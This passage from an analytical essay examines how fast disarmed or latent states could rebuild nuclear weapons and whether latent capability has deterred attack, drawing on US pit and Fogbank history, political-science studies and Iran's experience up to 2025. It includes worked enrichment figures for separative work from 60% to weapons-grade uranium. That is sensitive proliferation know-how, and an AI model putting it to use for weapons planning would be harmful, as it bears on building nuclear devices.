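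He blames management. Scientists and engineers do careful work when leaders respect their professional judgement, but in states with weak institutions, leaders often delay their own programmes by interfering. This is plausible, but the 17-year average comes from three very different cases. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Former nuclear powers have more in common with the earlier group of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which took between three and nine years.

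Technical forecasts of how soon countries could build nuclear weapons have tended to be too short. Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to produce nuclear bombs. Very few countries of any sort have built them since. Hymans warns that exaggerated forecasts can lead to war, as they did in Iraq in 2003. The same caution applies to estimates of how soon Iran could recover from the strikes of 2025 and 2026.

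### Iraq, Japan and South Africa

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its government ordered a crash programme to build a single nuclear weapon by the following spring. Iraq had not produced enough fissile material of its own, so it planned to take enriched uranium from the fuel of its research reactors. International inspectors checked this fuel about twice a year, and Iraq hoped to finish the weapon before they could raise the alarm.

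The American-led bombing that began in January 1991 ended the attempt after about five months. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Iraq had still not solved all the problems of producing fissile material or designing a weapon by the time it was defeated. Hymans dates the Iraqi programme from 1982, so eight years of work had not put the country within a few months of a bomb. Because the war interrupted the work, nobody knows whether Iraq needed two more months or two more years. Even complete success would have given it only one untested weapon and no material for another.

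Japan is the country most often described as close to a bomb. It has a large nuclear industry, tonnes of separated plutonium and rockets that can reach orbit. According to a 1999 American assessment, it could build a nuclear weapon within a year. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported that, according to an internal Japanese government study, a prototype warhead would take three to five years. Reed and Stillman's estimate for Japan is under three years.

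These forecasts may differ mainly in what they count as a weapon, since a warhead that fits on a missile is much harder to build than a simple device. All of them are untested expert judgements. Japan has never made a nuclear weapon, so even an accurate forecast for Japan would probably overstate the time that a recently disarmed nuclear power would need. Japan is a better comparison for such a power two generations after disarmament, when it would have a civilian nuclear industry but nobody who had worked on weapons.

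South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six, dismantled them around 1990 and revealed the programme in 1993. It has never tried to rebuild them, so its history can only suggest limits on how long rebuilding would take. South Africa took five years to build its first device, starting without fissile material or experience. In the early 1990s it still had its enriched uranium, by then under international inspection, and most of the people who had built the bombs. It could presumably have rebuilt in well under five years.

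It has since lost much of that advantage, because its weapons software and specialised equipment are gone and most of its bomb-makers will have retired or died. But MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the original programme took some short cuts to build a crude device, and a simple design is easier to rebuild than a sophisticated one. They add that American intelligence knew about this small, secret programme and could follow it in reasonable detail.

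### Forgetting how to make Fogbank

The United States has never disarmed, but it has twice had to relearn how to make part of a warhead. The better-known case is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76 warhead. American plants made Fogbank in the 1980s. Planning to refurbish the warheads began in 2000, and the work was due to start in 2007.

It then turned out that nobody could make Fogbank. According to Ford, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American warhead plants, had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Engineers built a new process, which had to comply with modern environmental and safety rules, but its product didn't quite match the original. They solved the problem in 2008, although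 at first they didn't know how.

Researchers later found that the old process had accidentally introduced an impurity that improved the material. The modern process was too clean, so workers now add a little of it on purpose. The original workers had not known about the impurity either, so interviewing them before they retired would not have revealed it, and only a running production line would have preserved the working process.

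Fogbank is good evidence that a country can lose a skill in about twenty years, but weaker evidence that losing it would cause a long delay. Recovering the skill made the work start about a year later than planned. The engineers also had an unusually strict target, because they needed a material equivalent to the one in a warhead that the country had tested decades earlier and no longer wanted to test. A country in a hurry could choose a design that does not need Fogbank.

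### Restarting the production of plutonium cores

The other case involves plutonium pits. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research group, American weapons plants ran continuously from the 1940s until 1989 and usually replaced warheads with newer designs before the old ones wore out. This kept their workers in practice. In 1989 the government closed Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made pits, because it had badly contaminated its surroundings with plutonium. The plant was halfway through making pits for the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles.

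With the Cold War ending, officials at first saw no need for more pits. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, scientists had to check that the warheads still worked by taking pits out of the stockpile and examining them. These pits needed replacing, so officials changed their minds. Los Alamos had to develop new machining, welding and inspection methods that met modern safety rules. It delivered its first pit in 2003. The new production method gave slightly different results from the old one, and the W88 had little margin for error, so no pit passed the NNSA's quality review until 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats closed.

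One expert told Ford that restarting after about ten years had been possible but really hard, and wondered how hard it would be after 20 or 50 years. Later US experience partly answers that question. Los Alamos made about 30 pits, stopped in the early 2010s, and then had to start again. In October 2024 the NNSA accepted the first pit from a new programme for use in the stockpile.

The programme plans to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update*. Defense Daily's *Savannah River Pit Facility Design 90% Complete in 2026, NNSA Exec Says* reported that an NNSA official expected the plant's design to be 90% complete in 2026. SRS Watch's *GAO* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a GAO report published that February, gives 2035 as the latest date for the plant to start operating, which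 would be 46 years after Rocky Flats closed.

Even this date looks uncertain. The GAO asked the NNSA in 2020 for a single schedule covering all its plutonium work, and Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that the agency has still not produced one. The NNSA also agreed in 2023 to prepare a full cost estimate by September 2025, then moved the date to 2026. As of April 2026, according to the GAO, it had no estimate that met the auditors' standards.

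### Which delays an emergency would remove

For much of those 46 years, the US government either did not want new pits or was in no hurry to get them, since it had thousands of finished warheads, so a disarmed United States would not necessarily need that long to rearm.

| Delay | Main cause | What a government in a hurry could do |
|---|---|---|
| No new pits in the early 1990s | Officials saw no need | Start at once |
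| First pit in 2003, approved pit in 2007 | Strict standards, with no nuclear tests | Accept more doubt, or test |
| Fogbank a year late | Lost skill and a cleaner process | Choose a different design |
| Savannah River plant not expected until 2035 | Construction, contractor and legal problems | Waive reviews and spend more, but still build the plant |

Lost skill does not seem to be the main problem at Savannah River. SRS Watch points to a poor performance review for the contractor, which received only 40% of its possible bonus, and to an environmental review that followed the group's own successful lawsuit. A government fighting for survival would probably not wait for the environmental review. Ford's interviewees doubted that environmental and safety rules would let the United States resume underground nuclear tests today, but Ford thought a president might waive them in a grave crisis.

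The NNSA has had similar trouble with uranium, although it never stopped processing it. The GAO reports that a replacement for a uranium building from 1945 will cost $10.35 billion and reach full operation in 2034, eight years later than planned. The NNSA blamed poor work by the contractor, late warning of cost overruns, and a shortage of workers. The trade magazine ENR reports that a court also ordered the government to reconsider parts of the project after environmental groups sued.

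The GAO found that the agency's large projects under construction had combined cost overruns of $4.8 billion and combined delays of 30 years by June 2025, up from $2.1 billion and 9 years in 2023. Much of this looks like the ordinary trouble governments have with big buildings. Money and emergency powers would help, but a country would still have to find builders and engineers who could do the work.

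The United States has also moved a production line without losing the ability to run it. In the 1990s it closed a factory in Florida that made a small warhead component and transferred the work to Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico. The old plant built up spare stock to cover the gap, and designers tried to make the component easier to produce. Sandia started production in 1999, but it could make at most about 1,500 units a year, compared with 6,900 at the old plant. Skill seems easier to preserve when a government plans how to keep it before closing a plant.

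Experienced people are the hardest thing to replace quickly. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that a newcomer needs five years to become useful and ten to become fully experienced. According to Dennis, the United States had only about 50 designers at that level even at the height of the Cold War. The illustrative schedule allows nine months for staff, and therefore assumes that most recruits have done the work before. If none had, and the country waited five years for its new designers to become useful, the total would rise from 22 months to 64, even if everything else went to plan.

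The American timetable may not apply to other countries. Russia remakes its warheads regularly, while the United States built its warheads once and then maintained them. For this reason, James Acton and two colleagues, whom Ford cites, thought Russia could probably produce far more pits a year than the United States. Russia's workers would also have had more recent practice when it disarmed.

### A crude bomb and a dependable arsenal

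A country that had disarmed recently, with fissile material in storage and experienced staff, could plausibly build a crude bomb within a year and perhaps within a few months. This estimate is mostly expert judgement. It fits the American assessment of Japan and Schelling's guess of a few weeks or less for India. Even MacKenzie and Spinardi, who emphasise how much skill the work requires, found nothing to rule out people building a crude device "reasonably quickly" if they were willing to take short cuts. A country without fissile material would probably need several years and, judging by programmes since 1970, could take decades or fail.

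A crude bomb might not work, but an enemy could not count on that. Suppose a country has five bombs, each with an independent 50% chance of exploding properly. The chance that at least one works is about 97%, which might be enough to deter an invasion. But if the country wants to destroy five enemy weapons plants with one bomb each, the chance that all five work is only about 3%. Crude weapons are therefore better for threatening a city than for disarming a rival, which slightly weakens Schelling's fear that the winner of a race would strike first. (In practice the chances would not be independent, since a flaw in the design could make all five fail.)

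A dependable arsenal requires many more weapons, good reasons to believe that they work, and safe ways to store, deliver and control them. The United States used to conduct about six nuclear tests for each new warhead it developed, and France reported needing up to 22, according to Buffett. A disarmed country would have to either trust designs it had not recently tested or break a test ban, which would reveal that it was rearming.

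Making enough pits is a bigger obstacle. Even if the United States reached its target of 80 pits a year, it would need twelve and a half years to make 1,000. Ford points out that officials sized the Los Alamos plant to maintain an existing stockpile, and that rearming might need a much larger plant. The RAND analysts' hope of hundreds or thousands of weapons within months is therefore realistic only if the country has kept its old pits. Inspectors could count these pits, and a treaty could require their destruction, so the time needed to rebuild a large arsenal depends heavily on whether disarming countries agree to give them up.

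The difference between a first bomb and a dependable arsenal is a problem for Schell's argument. He needs the threatened country to restore something like the old balance of terror, which takes an arsenal that can survive an attack. In Schelling's scenario, a country racing to rearm needs only a few bombs that will probably work. If those take months and a secure arsenal takes years, two countries that start rebuilding on the same day could still spend years fearing each other's weapons without having enough of their own to feel safe.

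## Whether latent capability has deterred attack since 1945

In a disarmed world, governments would depend for their defence on weapons they had not yet rebuilt. No country has been in quite that position, but since 1945 about twenty countries that never built a bomb have been able to make fissile material. Several of their leaders believed that this ability protected them, and political scientists have tried to find out whether they were right.

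### Threats that need no finished weapon

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann distinguishes three threats that a latent state can make. The mildest is deterrence by proliferation, in which a state threatens to build nuclear weapons but not to use them. A rival might want to prevent this even if the weapons were never used. The United States could use force against the governments of Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011, but North Korea's arsenal makes a similar operation there much riskier. Leaders may also suffer politically at home if an enemy gets the bomb while they are in office. In 1961 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. His threat failed, as most observers believe that Israel had assembled its first bomb by 1967. Egypt never built one.

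In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to finish a bomb during the war and then use it. In Fuhrmann's example, China and North Korea have to consider that Japan, which has no nuclear weapons today, could have one by the end of a long war. He argues that the delay matters less than it seems to, because governments at war usually think about nuclear weapons late. In Vietnam, the United States made its first real attempt to invoke them in October 1969, about four years after its combat troops arrived. Japan illustrates the idea but is a weak test of it, since anyone planning to attack Japan would also have to consider its alliance with the United States.

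The last kind, deterrence by doubt, works if the attacker can't rule out that the defender already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq, which in fact had no nuclear device, might use one on his troops as they crossed the desert. The coalition attacked despite this worry and liberated Kuwait in four days.

Fuhrmann does not count Israel after 1967 as an example of deterrence by doubt, although Israel has never confirmed having the bomb. Other governments have treated it as a nuclear power for decades, and including it would probably overstate latency's effectiveness.

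### Delay, cost and provocation

The delay before any punishment can weaken latent deterrence in several ways. Leaders have to foresee a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it imprudent to count on such "long-sighted wisdom" around the world. An attacker who does foresee the weapon may expect to win before it is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939. Even an attacker who doesn't expect to win in time may care less about a penalty that comes later. A leader who starts a war may have retired by the time the victim builds a bomb five years afterwards. Fuhrmann thinks this discounting weakens the threat to build a bomb much more than the threat to use one, because a nuclear attack would be horrific whether it came in a month or a year.

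Carrying out the threat would also hurt the defender. Fuhrmann cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. A small arsenal would cost a tiny fraction of that, so for most countries sanctions and damaged alliances are probably the larger deterrent to building one. Once a state has built the bomb, it also loses the ability to threaten to build it. Its enemies may therefore reasonably assume that it will not build one over something minor.

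Finally, the threat may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants to stop it from getting weapons. A rival might also use force to settle an unrelated dispute while it still has the advantage.

A latent state's threat to build weapons deters attack only if its rival believes that the state would probably not build them otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restrained state has a 10% chance of eventually building a bomb if its rival leaves it alone and a 50% chance if the rival attacks. Attacking makes a bomb 40 percentage points more likely, so the rival has a reason not to attack. Now suppose another state is racing for the bomb and has an 80% chance of getting it if nobody interferes, but bombing its plants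 would reduce this to 50%. The risk after an attack is the same in both cases, but attacking the second state makes a bomb 30 points less likely, so its latent capability may provoke an attack.

### When latency might work

Fuhrmann thinks a latent state can overcome these difficulties if it has enrichment or reprocessing plants that its enemies know about, if the stakes are high, and if it shows restraint. These conditions make success possible but don't guarantee it.

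A state that already has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant can be many years ahead of one starting from scratch. Countries have taken about six years on average to show that they could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, and about ten to produce either material in significant quantities. Only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop enrichment centrifuges succeeded.

Building the plants also signals that a government cares about keeping the nuclear option, because governments rarely accept the expense and diplomatic trouble otherwise. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, for example, the American ambassador wanted to warn Seoul that its whole security relationship with the United States was at stake. In the early 1980s Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb before Argentina, but Fuhrmann found that other governments worried about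 Argentina, which had an active programme, and not about Belgium, which had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974. If this comparison is typical, a disarmed country that closed its plants but kept its experts would deter attack less than its true rebuilding time would justify.

A mature programme is also harder to destroy. Israel could set back Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 by destroying a single site in each country, whereas Brazil has nine fuel-cycle facilities and six reactors spread over four states. Fuhrmann added that attackers might fear spreading radioactive material from working plants, but the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have weakened that argument.

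A threat to respond by building a bomb is easier to believe when the stakes are high. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody expected Japan to build one. But during the Falklands War of 1982, White House staff warned that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine nuclear capability virtually certain. The warning suggests that officials take this kind of risk seriously. Britain nevertheless fought on and won, and Argentina never built a bomb.

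A state shows restraint by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepting inspectors and avoiding work useful only for weapons, such as preparing a test site. This reassures rivals but weakens deterrence by doubt, because a neighbour that is certain the state has no bomb may see an opportunity to attack before the state gets one. A latent state therefore can't use all three threats to full effect at once.

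Because the theory has so many conditions, it is difficult to refute with individual cases. If latency fails to deter an attack, one can often argue that the stakes were too low or the state showed too little restraint. Fuhrmann also predicts that the benefits may be small and inconsistent even in good conditions. Comparing many states over many years is a better test.

### What the statistical studies found

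Researchers first had to decide which states were latent. Older datasets used general indicators such as steel production and the supply of chemists, and one gave Colombia and Peru the highest score in 2001, although neither could make fissile material. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, instead counted enrichment and reprocessing plants. They searched trade journals and other public sources on all 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants built between 1939 and 2012 in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. The peak year was 1987, when 22 countries were operating 99 plants.

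The dataset records each plant's size, dates, technology and any military use, and whether it began in secret, had foreign help or was under international safeguards. It may omit plants that are still secret, but this matters less for studying deterrence than for other purposes, because a plant no rival knows about can't deter anyone. In their own analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach treated any country with at least one working plant as latent. This put Yugoslavia, which could separate small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, in the same category as countries with industrial plants.

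They found preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to be the targets of militarised disputes, meaning incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Many of these incidents are minor. A standard list of militarised disputes includes the Russian flight into Japanese airspace, the kind of event that Fuhrmann later argued latency could not deter. If latent states face fewer disputes of both kinds, serious and trivial, something else about those countries may be part of the explanation.

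Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used the same kind of measure to examine a variety of military and bargaining outcomes, and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". On their evidence, the capability Iran kept under the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme was more likely to harm its economy and security than to help them. Critics of the agreement had feared that this capability would be a useful deterrent.

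Fuhrmann (2024) returned to the question with a different method in *Reaping Rewards*, a chapter of his book on latency. He estimated how becoming latent changed fatal military disputes, international crises, the similarity of countries' foreign policies, and the number of American troops stationed in a country. By then his list of sites had grown to about 250 in 33 countries. He also separated states that were racing for a bomb from states that were not.

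In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on the book, Fuhrmann (2024) explained that he matched or weighted cases to make them more comparable and then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that became latent with the change over the same years in similar states that did not. Suppose two rivals score 50 out of 100 for similarity in foreign policy, and the score rises to 56 after one of them opens an enrichment plant. If the score for comparable rivals without a plant rises from 50 to 51, the estimated effect of the plant is five points, or a tenth of the starting score.

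Fuhrmann measured how similar rivals' positions were by comparing their votes at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. When a restrained state became latent, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12% more similar, and the effect lasted at least six years. When a state racing for a bomb became latent, they became 10 to 32% less similar. Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those allied with the United States received more American troops after a short delay. For states racing for a bomb, latency deterred conflict much less reliably and brought arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

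The results on UN votes are the most precise but the least direct evidence on whether latency deters attack, because two governments can vote alike on dozens of resolutions and still fight over a border. More similar voting also doesn't show whether the rival moved towards the latent state or the reverse. The fall in crises is better evidence of deterrence, although some of it could be due to the extra American troops, which might protect an ally whether or not anyone feared its nuclear programme.

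The book also contains twenty case studies, ten of which examine what leaders thought. A secret Brazilian document of 1978 said that nuclear latency increased the country's bargaining power. The newspaper El País reported in 1987 that Spanish officials considered their capacity to make nuclear weapons a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. In the early 2000s North Korean officials handed a glass jar of plutonium to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and told his group that they had now seen North Korea's deterrent. These cases show that governments have tried to deter with latency, but not that it worked. North Korea tested a bomb a few years later, so its leaders evidently wanted more than latent capability.

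### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is that the earlier studies mixed states with different intentions. Suppose latency reduces crises by 20% for restrained states and increases them by 20% for states racing towards a bomb. A study with equal numbers of both would find no effect. Fuhrmann criticises the earlier work, including his own, for not identifying when latency deters. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because Fuhrmann and Tkach also grouped all latent states together and still found a benefit.

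The studies also looked at different outcomes, so both results could be right. A country might suffer fewer border incidents because its neighbours fear its nuclear potential, while the United States threatens it with sanctions for the same reason. Fuhrmann and Tkach would count the first as a benefit, and Mehta and Whitlark's wider range of outcomes could include the second as a burden.

A more serious problem is that countries don't become latent at random. Those with dangerous neighbours have more reason to want the option of a bomb. In this invented example, latency halves every country's yearly risk of attack:

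| | Countries with dangerous neighbours | Countries with peaceful neighbours | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 15 countries at 5% | 5 countries at 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Not latent | 5 countries at 10% | 75 countries at 1% | 1.6% |

A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that latency more than doubles the risk of attack, when it actually halves it. Comparing averages can also make latency look more protective than it is. Enrichment plants are expensive, and many of the countries that can afford them are rich and have powerful allies. Germany and Japan might have suffered few attacks even if they had never built such plants.

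Comparing each country with its own past, as Fuhrmann did, removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, and matching on known characteristics can remove the effect of some others. But some bias can remain. For example, a government may start an enrichment programme at the worst moment in a feud. If the feud then cools for other reasons, the programme will appear to have helped.

The threats a country faces also affect whether it chooses restraint. One that expects an invasion may race to build a bomb, while one that feels fairly safe can stop short. Some of the difference Fuhrmann found between restrained and unrestrained states could therefore come from those threats rather than from restraint itself. He tried to reduce this problem by matching comparable cases, but nobody can fully measure how threatened a past government felt.

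There are also few cases. If 20 latent states were each observed for 25 years, with a 2% risk of serious attack per state per year, we would expect ten attacks. If latency halved the risk, we would expect five, but chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7% of the time even if latency had no effect. Researchers can get larger numbers by counting crises, minor disputes or votes, which is presumably one reason they do, but those outcomes are weaker evidence of whether latency prevents wars.

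### Stopping at the threshold on purpose

Some countries have tried to get close to building a bomb and stay there. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear device within about three to six months of deciding to. They treat threshold status as a strategy, and reserve "latency" for capability that a country accumulates without intending to create a weapons option. Besides technical capability, their definition requires military preparations and a plan for using threshold status politically while holding back from building a weapon.

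The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves considerable room for latent capability. It forbids members to manufacture nuclear weapons but doesn't define manufacture, and a member can withdraw with 90 days' notice. Levite and Dalton explain that negotiators accepted this because many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option of building it in an emergency. Negotiators of a disarmament treaty would be tempted to make a similar compromise.

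Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argued that countries using nuclear latency to win concessions from Washington do best with a moderate amount. If a country is decades from a bomb, there is little reason to offer it concessions. But if it is very close, other governments may assume that it will build the bomb whatever they offer. Volpe accepts that non-proliferation agreements can signal restraint, but thinks that once a state has produced fissile material, it would have to give up too much to make the signal convincing. Fuhrmann is more optimistic that states close to a bomb can reassure others, and expects that being closer generally brings more influence.

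The bargains that Levite and Dalton describe fit Volpe's argument fairly well. In the 1950s Sweden explored nuclear weapons and obtained civilian nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection from the United States. Italy drew American attention to its joint weapons work with France and Germany, and later gained a part in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements. With South Korea, the United States instead threatened to withdraw its protection if the country continued its weapons effort. In all three cases latency mattered largely because the United States cared about proliferation and had protection to offer or withhold.

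A threshold state can also use its position to behave more aggressively, for example by sponsoring attacks on a neighbour and threatening to build a bomb if the neighbour retaliates too strongly. Levite and Dalton note that analysts usually associate this behaviour with countries that have nuclear weapons, but that a threshold state may be tempted too. In a disarmed world, the ability to rebuild could therefore protect a state that commits small acts of aggression, as well as deter large attacks against it.

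Remaining at the threshold is also hard, because a government has to keep paying for plants and experts for a weapon it has decided not to build. Scientists and officials may press it to build the weapon anyway. Levite and Dalton suggest that such pressure may help explain why India tested weapons in 1998, after roughly two decades of holding back.

By one count, 21 countries explored nuclear weapons without ever obtaining them, and relatively few of these tried to remain at the threshold. Some accepted an ally's protection instead, others decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, and in some, such as Japan, domestic opposition to nuclear weapons was strong. This record casts doubt on latency as an easy substitute for a bomb. But many of these countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, which no country could do after complete disarmament.

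Latency did not necessarily protect the threshold states that nobody attacked. Levite and Dalton find that governments tend to put off decisions about using force because they hope for better information, fear escalation, or expect that bombing would delay a programme only briefly and make its owners more determined. American officials debated how to stop China's nuclear programme in the 1950s and 1960s but never attacked it. Some of these reasons resemble deterrence by proliferation, since a government may hold back for fear that bombing would lead the target to build a bomb, but indecision alone could also leave a state unattacked. Even a long peace can end, as it did for Iran, whose threshold capability failed to deter major attacks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Fuhrmann has since revisited his own argument in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really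 Work?* (2026).

### From an armed world to a disarmed one

All of this evidence comes from a world with nuclear arsenals and alliances, so it does not test Schell's proposal to replace nuclear weapons with latency.

Latency probably looks better today than it would after disarmament. Japan and Germany have lived under American nuclear protection, so it's hard to tell how much their own latent capability contributed to their safety. If nuclear weapons have also made the great powers more cautious, latent states have benefited from that caution. The United States has often rewarded restraint with a promise of nuclear protection, which it couldn't make if it had no nuclear weapons.

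Other features of the data make latency look like a weaker deterrent than it would be after disarmament. Many of the latent states had small or slow programmes, whereas a recently disarmed nuclear power would have experienced staff and perhaps tonnes of fissile material. A state that built its first bomb today would join nine other nuclear powers, but in a disarmed world it would be the only one, so its rivals would have much more to fear. Those rivals would also have no nuclear weapons of their own. When the United States attacked Iraq in 1991, it had thousands of warheads in case the war went badly, and a disarmed United States would have to take Schwarzkopf's worry more seriously.

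The prospect of a monopoly could also make attacks more likely, and the historical record is least helpful on this point. No latent state since the 1940s could hope to dominate the world by finishing a bomb first. Brazil, for example, would still have been far weaker than the existing nuclear powers if it had built one in 1985. The race Schelling describes depends on the prospect of dominance, so the absence of such races among latent states since then is poor evidence that he was wrong.

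The finding most likely to carry over to a disarmed world is that rivals respond to what they think a latent state intends. They do so because attacking a state that would otherwise remain unarmed may lead it to build weapons, and that reason would hold even if nobody already had them. But restraint would be harder to judge, because Fuhrmann's restrained states avoided the overt weapons work that Schell's treaty would permit. Inspectors could confirm that each country stayed at its agreed level of readiness, but if that level was a month from a bomb, every country would look rather like the states Fuhrmann classes as racing.

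The two pairs of rivals since 1945 whose situations most resembled a disarmed world were Argentina and Brazil, and India and Pakistan. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil had its own enrichment programme and prepared two shafts for nuclear tests. Neither built a bomb. Brazil sealed its shafts in 1990, and the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. India and Pakistan had gone further by the 1990s and could have assembled weapons within hours or days. In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The next year Pakistan started a limited war with India at Kargil, which at least shows that finished weapons don't prevent every attack either.

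India also had a nuclear-armed neighbour in China, so its tests weren't simply a response to Pakistan. Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear-armed neighbour, and after complete disarmament no country would, which makes their example encouraging. But they had not fought each other for more than a century, whereas the United States, Russia and China would bring much more dangerous quarrels into a disarmed world.

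## Iran's latent capability under attack, 2023 to 2026

Iran spent two decades acquiring the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly but did not build one. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants, and in February 2026 they attacked the country again on a larger scale. Iranian officials had openly threatened to build a bomb if attacked, so the case is the clearest recent test of whether such threats deter attack. It also gives some evidence of how much latent capability can survive bombing.

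The fullest account of Iranian thinking up to early 2025 is *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, by Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official who worked on Iran. Brewer drew on public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He therefore had to infer what Iran's leaders privately believed, and he accepts that they did not all think alike.

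### A few weeks from bomb material

Iran halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack. It then concentrated on enriching uranium, which Brewer thinks was in important part, and perhaps mainly, a way to keep the option of a bomb. By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks, and for several more soon afterwards. It would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon, and American intelligence agencies judged that it was not doing the main work this required. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a fatwa against nuclear weapons, which officials often cited when they denied wanting a bomb.

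Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 60%. Weapons grade is about 90%, but the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort, so 60% uranium needs little further work. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units from natural uranium (if the waste is 0.3% enriched), but only about 3 units from 60% uranium (if the waste is 5% enriched).

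If a bomb needs 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium, a small workshop that can do 1,000 units of separative work a year would need more than five years to produce enough for each bomb from natural uranium. It would need only about a month if it started with uranium already enriched to 60%.

Iran had two other means of deterring attack. It supported armed groups across the region, the most capable being Hezbollah in Lebanon, and it had a large arsenal of missiles and drones. Israel and the United States had to expect retaliation from both if they bombed the nuclear plants.

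### Nuclear threats during the regional war

On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian group Hamas, an Iranian ally, attacked Israel, and Israel invaded Gaza. For about six months afterwards, Iran's leaders seem to have thought their nuclear position was an advantage. In November they sped up production of uranium enriched to 60%. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without nuclear weapons. His predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox.

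Brewer thinks this had some effect on Washington. Iranian-backed groups attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States first hit back. The United States also persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran formally in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. But the Biden administration also held back because it was trying to stop a regional war. After a militia killed three American soldiers in January 2024, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the attacks on its forces there stopped.

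The threats became explicit in April 2024, after Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Damascus and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the general responsible for guarding its nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them might make Iran reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Fuhrmann calls this kind of threat deterrence by proliferation. Israel's small reply destroyed air-defence equipment near a nuclear site but left the site alone, so Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked. In May, Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran would have no choice but to change its doctrine if its existence was in danger.

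Over the following months Iran lost most of its other protection. Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October and did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air defences and twelve machines for mixing missile fuel.

Iran made fewer nuclear threats at this point, though one might have expected more. When reporters asked whether Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Eslami stressed how many steps this would take and mentioned the 90 days' notice. Brewer concludes that Iran's leaders had come to see the threats as more likely to invite an attack than to prevent one.

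Meanwhile, American and Israeli intelligence noticed that Iranian scientists were quietly doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that could help them build a bomb. By July 2024 the American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work on a weapon. Around the end of 2024, Iran reportedly began to explore a cruder design that it could finish sooner. The American and Israeli governments therefore had reason to disbelieve Iran's public reassurances.

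### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes, found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

Israel attacked nuclear sites, weapons scientists, missile forces and senior commanders over twelve days. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a tunnel network at Isfahan. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. They did not destroy the uranium enriched to 60%, which according to Brewer lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

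Israel had now done what Iranian officials had said would make them build a bomb. Iran instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors, and it has not tested or announced a weapon since. Its leaders may have been unwilling to carry out the threat, or the bombing may have left them unable to.

### The second war and the position in November 2026

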